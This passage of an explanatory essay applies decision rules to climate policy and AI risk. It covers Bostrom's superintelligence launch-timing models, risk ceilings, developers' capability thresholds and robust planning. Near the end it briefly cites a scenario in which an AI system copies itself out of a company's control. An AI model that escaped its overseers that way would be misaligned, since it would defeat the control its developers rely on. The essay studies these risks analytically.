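$$\lambda\int_{2/E}^{\infty}\theta\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $p$ is the probability density of $\theta$. In one well-known estimate, $p$ falls only as fast as $1/\theta^2$. Each tenfold range of $\theta$ then adds the same amount to the integral, so the total is infinite. A researcher can still match the 66% target by reducing $\lambda$ as the calculation includes more of the extreme values, but $\lambda$ then approaches zero. If scientists later rule out the extreme values, the integral becomes finite while $\lambda$ remains almost zero. The planner would then stop cutting emissions, even though the most likely sensitivities had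 barely changed.

Held suggests that the penalty should stop rising at some very high temperature, since nobody would care whether the Earth became as hot as Venus or one degree hotter. This makes the integral finite, but above that temperature the planner again has no reason to prevent further warming. The cap therefore has to be high enough that it never affects a realistic choice.

A penalty on temperature alone also ignores other harms. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could limit warming at much lower cost than cutting emissions, so a planner who considers only temperature would rely on it completely. In work that Held reviews, accounting for just its side effects on rainfall patterns reduced the savings from nearly 100% of the cost of emission cuts to about half.

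### Combining a target with damage estimates

Cost-risk analysis assumes that planners know nothing about climate damage except that they want to stay below the line. Researchers have estimated some kinds of damage, however, and Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz have developed a method that includes them. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) announced the publication of their paper in July 2026. They call the method cost-benefit-risk analysis. It subtracts the known damage from economic output and keeps a smaller penalty for the rest, so the planner maximizes the expected value of

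$$U(\text{consumption after known damage})-k\lambda R(T)$$

added up over time, with later years discounted. $R(T)$ is the number of degrees above 2 °C, and $k$ is the share of the original penalty that remains. If $k$ is 0, the method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

In the test Avakumović describes, the damage estimate covers crop yields, deaths and the effect of heat on workers' productivity, and comes from a model of the world economy with 60 regions and 30 sectors. Avakumović and Blanz put it into MIND with 20 equally likely climate sensitivities and looked for the value of $k$ that gave a 65% chance of staying below 2 °C. They also tried a higher damage estimate from the research literature and worked out which simple damage curve would meet the target without any penalty.

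| Damage estimate | Loss of output at 2 °C | Loss of output at 3 °C | Share of the penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, deaths and productivity | 3.7% | 7.9% | 42% |
| Curve chosen to match the target | 3.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Higher estimate from the literature | 4.0% | 9.0% | None: cuts exceed the target |

Since 42% of the penalty remains, Avakumović and Blanz conclude that the three kinds of damage explain 58% of the risk behind the 2 °C target. The estimate omits many other kinds of damage, so Avakumović thinks the target may be too lenient. With the higher estimate, cost-benefit analysis alone leads to temperatures about 10% lower than the target requires, so no positive penalty can make the analysis match the target.

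The 58% is the share of the penalty that planners can drop, not the share of all climate damage that researchers have counted. The two differ because similar damage curves can need very different penalties. The first two curves in the table are very close, and the first is even slightly higher at 2 °C, yet one needs 42% of the penalty and the other needs none. This happens because the size of the penalty has a very uneven effect on emissions. Removing the first 70% of it changes total emissions by just over 100 billion tonnes of carbon, while removing the last 30% changes them by more than 200 billion. The 58% also depends on what emission cuts cost in MIND, since a smaller penalty would meet the same target if cuts were cheaper.

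The test supports Held's prediction that a chance constraint and cost-risk analysis lead to almost the same policy when nobody learns anything. With an updated climate model, emissions under the two approaches never differ by more than 1.3%.

Avakumović and Blanz also find that temperatures depend much more on climate sensitivity than on how much of the penalty remains. The University of Hamburg presents this as a guide to where research may matter most. But the value of learning the sensitivity depends on how much the planner could save by changing the plan, so a wide range of temperatures under a given plan doesn't show that value. In the two-sensitivity case with a penalty of 12, learning is worth 1 when deep cuts cost 10. If they cost only 1.1, the planner would make them anyway, and learning would be worth about 0.07, although sensitivity would be just as uncertain.

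## Threshold and expected-value rules in decisions about AI risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that people will die while we wait for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, although waiting is often treated as the cautious choice. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and he often recommends launching at a level of risk that a follower of Maxipok would wait years to reduce.

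### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

In the simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence either now or never. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability $x$ of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

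$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,\quad\text{or}\quad x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 0.97$$

Bostrom therefore compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

This calculates expected value in years of life, so a 3% chance of 1,400 years counts for slightly more than 40 years for certain. The highest acceptable risk depends on how much life a success would add. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

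Under the same assumptions, a threshold rule can set very different limits on acceptable risk. Suppose someone wants the best chance of living at least $T$ more years, perhaps until their children have grown up. If the yearly death rate is a constant 1/40 without an AI launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one, launching improves that chance only if the probability $x$ that the launch is fatal satisfies $x<1-e^{-(1/40-1/1400)T}$.

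| Years the person wants to live | Chance without a launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 78% | 22% |
| 40 | 37% | 62% |
| 100 | 8% | 91% |

Under a threshold rule, someone with a modest goal should refuse a risk that they would take if they were maximizing expected value. But a person who wants to live another century may be unlikely to do so without taking the risk, like a bird in winter that can't survive on the food from a reliable patch.

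### How long to wait

In the next model, people can also choose when to launch. Safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, so a launch at time $t$ fails with probability $p(t)=p_0e^{-rt}$. If $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, life expectancy is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\big(1-p(t)\big)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

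The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second covers the years afterwards, for those who live to see the launch and survive it. Bostrom finds the best launch time by setting the derivative to zero. Rearranging the result gives a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as

$$p(t)\le\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

The starting risk $p_0$ no longer appears in the formula, so anyone who maximizes life expectancy in this model acts as though there were a fixed ceiling on risk, but the death rate and the speed of safety research determine that ceiling. The waiting times below are from Bostrom, and the ceilings are calculated from the formula.

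| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The 97% figure is the special case in which waiting doesn't make the launch any safer. When research is fast, another year removes a lot of risk, so it pays to hold out for a low level, but that level arrives soon. The longest waits come from high starting risks and slow progress. With a starting risk of 95% and a 1% yearly cut, the best wait is about 31 years. (The paper lists 14.3, an error that one reader found by rerunning the model.)

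The highest risk a person should accept also depends on their age. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left does best to launch when the risk is 48%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 11%. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as many theories of fairness do, would probably favor an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have the least to lose.

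### What the later models change

Discounting future years makes people more cautious, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies far in the future. At 3% a year, with no safety progress, the ceiling on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the ceiling would be only 45%, so the arbitrary figure of 1,400 years hardly matters with discounting.

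Making life after the launch better as well as longer raises the highest acceptable risk. If life is twice as good, this ceiling rises from 44% to 72%. But the effect has a limit when waiting reduces risk. If risk falls by 10% a year, the ceiling can't exceed 34% however good life becomes, because people still want to reach that life safely.

Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so Bostrom also considers a model in which extra years are worth less the more years a person already has. Suppose life after the launch is twice as good, the discount rate is 3%, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best wait before launching then rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, when the risk is still about 21%.

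Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI takes five years to arrive and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives. If people could also speed up development, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to get to AGI at once and still pause for 1.3 years.

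The last model adds safety tests. The system's starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. A test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. If researchers ran one test at the outset, a pass would lower the estimated risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to 80%. The best plan is then to launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones. Testing always raises expected utility in this model, whereas information can have negative value under a chance constraint.

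### What the calculation leaves out

The paper's main limitation, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that it ignores people who don't exist yet. He leaves the analysis that would include them for future work. The paper also assumes that someone can choose the launch date, whereas in practice a badly designed pause could push development to less careful countries, move it into military programmes or become a permanent ban. He says the models don't by themselves support any policy.

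In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström regards such statements as a way to deny responsibility for reckless advice, and argues that Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish this analysis before the other one. There is some evidence that people will read the paper as advice. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a headline that ended "so we should go for it".

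Häggström's deeper objection is that the models include people's well-being but mostly leave out what they want. Many people care about future generations, and few would accept a substantial chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement the paper doesn't discuss. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

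Given that reply, it matters how much the answer changes when future people get some weight. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. People alive today can still expect about 1,000 more years of life. The life-expectancy curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a small sacrifice of life expectancy greatly reduces the risk.

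A follower of Maxipok would wait longer. Let $h$ be the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, and suppose a successful launch ends that risk. The chance of an okay outcome is $e^{-ht}(1-p(t))$, which is highest when the risk at launch has fallen to $h/(h+r)$. If $h$ is 0.1% and the other numbers are unchanged, the best plan under Maxipok is to wait about 29 years and launch at a risk of 0.9%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 96%, compared with 81% for a launch after 8 months, although about half the people alive today would die of ordinary causes before the launch. If $h$ were 1%, the wait would be about 8 years.

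The two approaches differ so much because Bostrom's models measure extinction only by the deaths it causes. He notes that the risk in the formula can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A 19% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 19% of people, but only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

Readers also pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. In the simplest model, if such a future is as bad as a successful launch is good, each percentage point of its probability lowers the acceptable risk of extinction by two points. Another reader objected that the paper tests what would happen if death rates fell without AGI but never estimates how likely that is. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the 19% ceiling would fall to 10%.

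### A fixed ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

A government could set the acceptable risk in advance instead of calculating it. Bostrom mentions people who would ask for an indefinite moratorium even if the chance of annihilation were only 1 in 10. Such a ceiling is a chance constraint, and the timing model can show what people alive today would lose under it. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

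| Ceiling on risk | Wait | Share of people who die before the launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (highest life expectancy) | 8 months | 2% | 1,121 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 15% | 1,075 years |
| 5% | 13 years | 28% | 968 years |
| 1% | 28 years | 51% | 701 years |

Reducing the risk from 19% to about 10% sacrifices very little by this measure, while reducing it from 5% to 1% sacrifices more than a quarter of the remaining life expectancy. Someone who cares about future generations may find even the last reduction worth the loss, as the Maxipok calculation suggests.

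A ceiling also needs some justification for its number. One could compare the expected deaths at that level of risk with the deaths that already happen. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as now occur in 16 months. The comparison gives the number some meaning, but only for people who think extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves.

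People who agree on a risk ceiling can still disagree about whether a system meets it. If the ceiling is 1%, someone who puts the risk at 0.5% would launch today, while someone who puts it at 20% would wait for decades. Agreeing on a ceiling settles their disagreement about the value of the future but not their disagreement about probability, which may be larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues for a global ban, think disaster is almost certain with current methods.

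The ceiling must also specify whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each launch a system with an independent 1% risk, the total risk is about 9.6%, even though every developer has obeyed a 1% ceiling. A global ceiling would require dividing the permitted risk among developers, much as climate agreements divide emissions.

### Capability thresholds in developers' safety policies

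AI developers' safety policies use a different kind of threshold, based on what a system can do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as they stood in early 2026. When a system reached one of these thresholds, the developer had to add safeguards, and the policies firmly committed the developer to halt or withhold deployment if the safeguards weren't in place.

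Testing for a dangerous capability is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, supports basing security measures on demonstrated capabilities, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the developer is accepting.

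Suppose a system that can help make a bioweapon has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if the developer releases it without safeguards, and 0.1% with them. The developer's tests miss the capability in 5% of the systems that have it, and these go out unprotected. For a system with the capability, the total risk is

$$0.95\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.10\approx 0.6\%$$

More than four fifths of this total comes from missed cases. Making the safeguards twice as good would reduce the total only to about 0.55%, while halving the number of missed cases would reduce it to 0.35%. Mengesha cites research showing that even sophisticated capability tests fail to capture how risks develop in the real world, so the tests' error rate may be the most important number in such a policy. False alarms also do harm by creating pressure to relax the standard.

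#### When competitors don't stop

If one developer halts, another may launch instead. Suppose a careful developer's launch has a 5% risk of catastrophe and a rival's would have 12%. If the careful developer stops, the rival launches with probability $q$, and otherwise nobody does. Stopping reduces the total risk only if $0.12q<0.05$, so $q$ must be below about 42%. If the careful developer instead followed a rule that limited the risk of catastrophe from its own launches to 1%, it would stop whatever $q$ was.

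Anthropic's policy addressed this problem with a clause that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. Mengesha approves of making the condition public, but points out that the clause relaxes a commitment and does nothing to limit the damage. If every developer has such a clause, a single careless developer may release all the others from their commitments, and the total risk may be higher than if the others had kept to their limits.

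Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a developer with a clear lead to pause for extra safety work, because this requires no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the lead was only a few months when he wrote, and the optimal pause in the models is often more than a year. Pausing for longer than the lead would require a government moratorium or an international agreement, and Bostrom thinks both carry a greater risk of lasting too long.

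#### Binding triggers or regular reassessment

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating thresholds as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People struggle to specify in advance which capability will matter, and they argue about its significance when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to decide when to reconsider a plan, for example when AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks.

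Mengesha wants actors to commit more firmly, because each needs to know what the others will do. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players can avoid a shared loss if they collectively contribute enough. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. They might also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

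Both arguments have merit, and they apply to different parts of a policy. A government can commit in advance to notify others, share information or pause a launch for a month, since these steps do little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. It has more reason to avoid committing in advance to a ten-year ban. But if everything is left to reassessment, a company under competitive pressure will usually find a reason to continue.

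### Choosing between two programmes

A funder with a fixed budget faces a choice that can be set out with the formula MacAskill and Assadi used. Suppose the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is 0.80 and the future is worth 1 if humanity avoids it. Programme A, perhaps research on keeping AI systems under human control, would raise the chance to 0.82. Programme B, perhaps work on sharing power fairly after AGI arrives, would make the surviving future 5% more valuable. The gains are

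$$A:\;0.82\times 1-0.80=0.02\qquad B:\;0.80\times 1.05-0.80=0.04$$

Someone who maximizes expected value funds B, while a follower of Maxipok funds A because B does nothing to prevent catastrophe. B has to raise the value of the future by at least 2.5% to match A's expected value, since $0.80\times 0.025=0.02$.

The choice also depends on how likely catastrophe is. B helps only if humanity survives, so its expected gain shrinks as catastrophe becomes more likely, while A's two extra percentage points are worth 0.02 regardless. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.40 instead of 0.80, the two programmes are equally good, and below 0.40 A is better. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can therefore both maximize expected value and agree about what each programme achieves, but the pessimist may still fund A while the optimist funds B.

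Now suppose the funder is unsure about the effects. A's gain could be from 0.01 to 0.03. B's could be from −0.02 to 0.10, and it could be negative because designing institutions for a world with AGI might lock in a bad design. The table shows how much of each range meets various thresholds.

| Smallest acceptable gain | Share of A's range | Share of B's range | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83% | A |
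| 0.01 | 100% | 75% | A |
| 0.016 | 70% | 70% | Equal |
| 0.02 | 50% | 67% | B |
| 0.03 | 0% | 58% | B |

The funder's choice changes at a threshold of 0.016, and nothing in the problem makes that number special. A threshold of zero is the easiest to defend because it separates helping from doing harm, but the harm here is an ordinary loss of value, with no jump at zero. These thresholds also apply to the difference the funder makes, which raises the question of why a benevolent funder should care about their own impact.

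Other rules for uncertain cases also lead to different choices. Maximin selects A because its worst result, a gain of 0.01, is better than B's. Minimax regret selects B because a funder who chose B could miss out on at most 0.05, while one who chose A could miss out on as much as 0.09, if A gained 0.01 when B would have gained 0.10.

Expected value still favors B if every point in each range is equally likely, but correcting for the optimizer's curse may reverse this. Suppose comparable programmes gain 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two ranges describe errors in the estimates. Shrinking the estimates towards that average leaves A at about 0.019 and reduces B to about 0.018. B's estimate falls much more because its range is six times as wide. A slightly more generous prior would put B ahead again.

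A pilot study could help more than a change of rule. If the funder could learn B's true gain first, they would fund B whenever it exceeded 0.02 and A otherwise. With all values in B's range equally likely, the expected gain would be

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.06+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.02\approx 0.047$$

compared with 0.04 for funding B straight away. The study is worth having if it costs less than 0.007 in the same units. For work on events that might happen only once, however, even a good pilot would probably reveal only part of B's effect.

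### Robust methods for AI policy

Several researchers think planners should stop relying on a single forecast of how AI will develop. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues more generally against relying on a single forecast when human activity is growing so fast that some transformation of society is inevitable. Mengesha applies this argument to AI and recommends robust decision making (RDM).

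Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures. Forecasts differ too much for planners to choose the best policy for one date. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116. Estimates have since moved earlier, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years.

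Their examples of robust investments for governments include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, monitoring and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives early, and waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it arrives late. Suppose preparation costs 1 and being unprepared for an early arrival costs 20. Preparation is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of an early arrival above 5%, so people who say 10% and 90% can both support it. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if one imagines a large enough disaster, and that excessive regulation has harms that are hard to see, such as preventing research.

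Robust investments such as better testing are also the easy decisions, since few people object to them. Deciding whether to launch or ban superintelligence is harder because either choice would be very good in some futures and terrible in others.

#### A small example of a robust analysis

Mengesha's paper proposes an institution and the RAND review assesses forecasting methods, so neither tests AI policies against simulated futures. Bostrom's formula for life expectancy is simple enough to show how such a test might work. The example here compares four plans, which are to launch now or to wait 2, 5 or 15 years, across twelve futures. Each future combines a starting risk of 5%, 20%, 50% or 80% with a yearly cut in risk of 1%, 10% or 50%.

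| Plan | Average life expectancy | Futures with at least 600 years | Futures with at least 1,250 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 858 | 9 | 3 | 929 |
| Wait 2 years | 983 | 10 | 4 | 346 |
| Wait 5 years | 989 | 11 | 0 | 160 |
| Wait 15 years | 842 | 10 | 0 | 397 |

Waiting five years has the highest average life expectancy, the smallest maximum regret and the most futures above the lower threshold. If an acceptable result means at least 1,250 years, waiting two years does best, and waiting five years never reaches that threshold. Launching now can turn out much worse than waiting. If risk starts at 80% and halves every year, launching now gives a life expectancy of 280 years, compared with about 1,209 after a five-year wait.

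The average depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the three that start at 80%, waiting two years has a higher average (1,107) than waiting five (1,078). Choosing the list of futures is therefore partly a choice of probabilities, as it was for carbon taxes and batteries. The choice of score matters even more. If the analyst scores each plan by the chance that the launch itself avoids extinction, waiting 15 years is best in all twelve futures.

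### How AI differs from water planning

Nobody has a model of superintelligence comparable to the one the Bureau of Reclamation used for the Colorado. Sarma and colleagues report that the influential models of when AGI will arrive come from small teams, that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results, and that some inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The arrival of AGI is also a one-time event, so forecasters have no past successes and failures to learn from. The example above assumes, without data, that risk falls by a constant proportion each year, and running the formula in a thousand futures instead of twelve wouldn't provide evidence for that assumption.

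A simulation can still show which assumptions a plan depends on, but not how often the plan would succeed. If an analyst reports that an AI policy works in 80% of simulated futures, that figure depends more on which futures were simulated than on the policy.

Forecasts can affect AI development, unlike the flow of a river, because companies and governments respond to them. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to Moore's law, a prediction about the growing number of transistors on a chip that became a target the industry planned around. A forecast of early AGI may attract money and talent that bring AGI closer.

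Rivals may also respond to a policy by looking for its weak point. Suppose a country can react to a treaty limiting AI training in four ways, and the treaty works against three of them. An analyst who treats the four reactions as equally likely will report a success rate of 75%. But if the country prefers the fourth, which might be moving its training to a secret site, the treaty will fail every time. Analysts therefore need to model what each party wants. Planning for the worst case makes more sense in such cases than it does for the weather, which doesn't respond to plans.

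The line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes is also less clear for AI than for a dam. Hoover Dam stops producing electricity below a known water level. Mengesha gives an example of an ambiguous case that existing policies don't cover, in which an AI system might copy itself out of a company's control but then fail to improve itself. A planner has to decide whether such cases are acceptable before counting the futures that meet the threshold.

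Some decisions about AI can't be reversed, unlike the two-year rules for the Colorado. Other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, and Mengesha argues that this may be too slow or too harmful for advanced AI. Irreversibility is a strong reason to value plans that keep options open, such as testing a finished system before releasing it widely. But delay also has irreversible effects, since people who die during a pause will not benefit from the launch.
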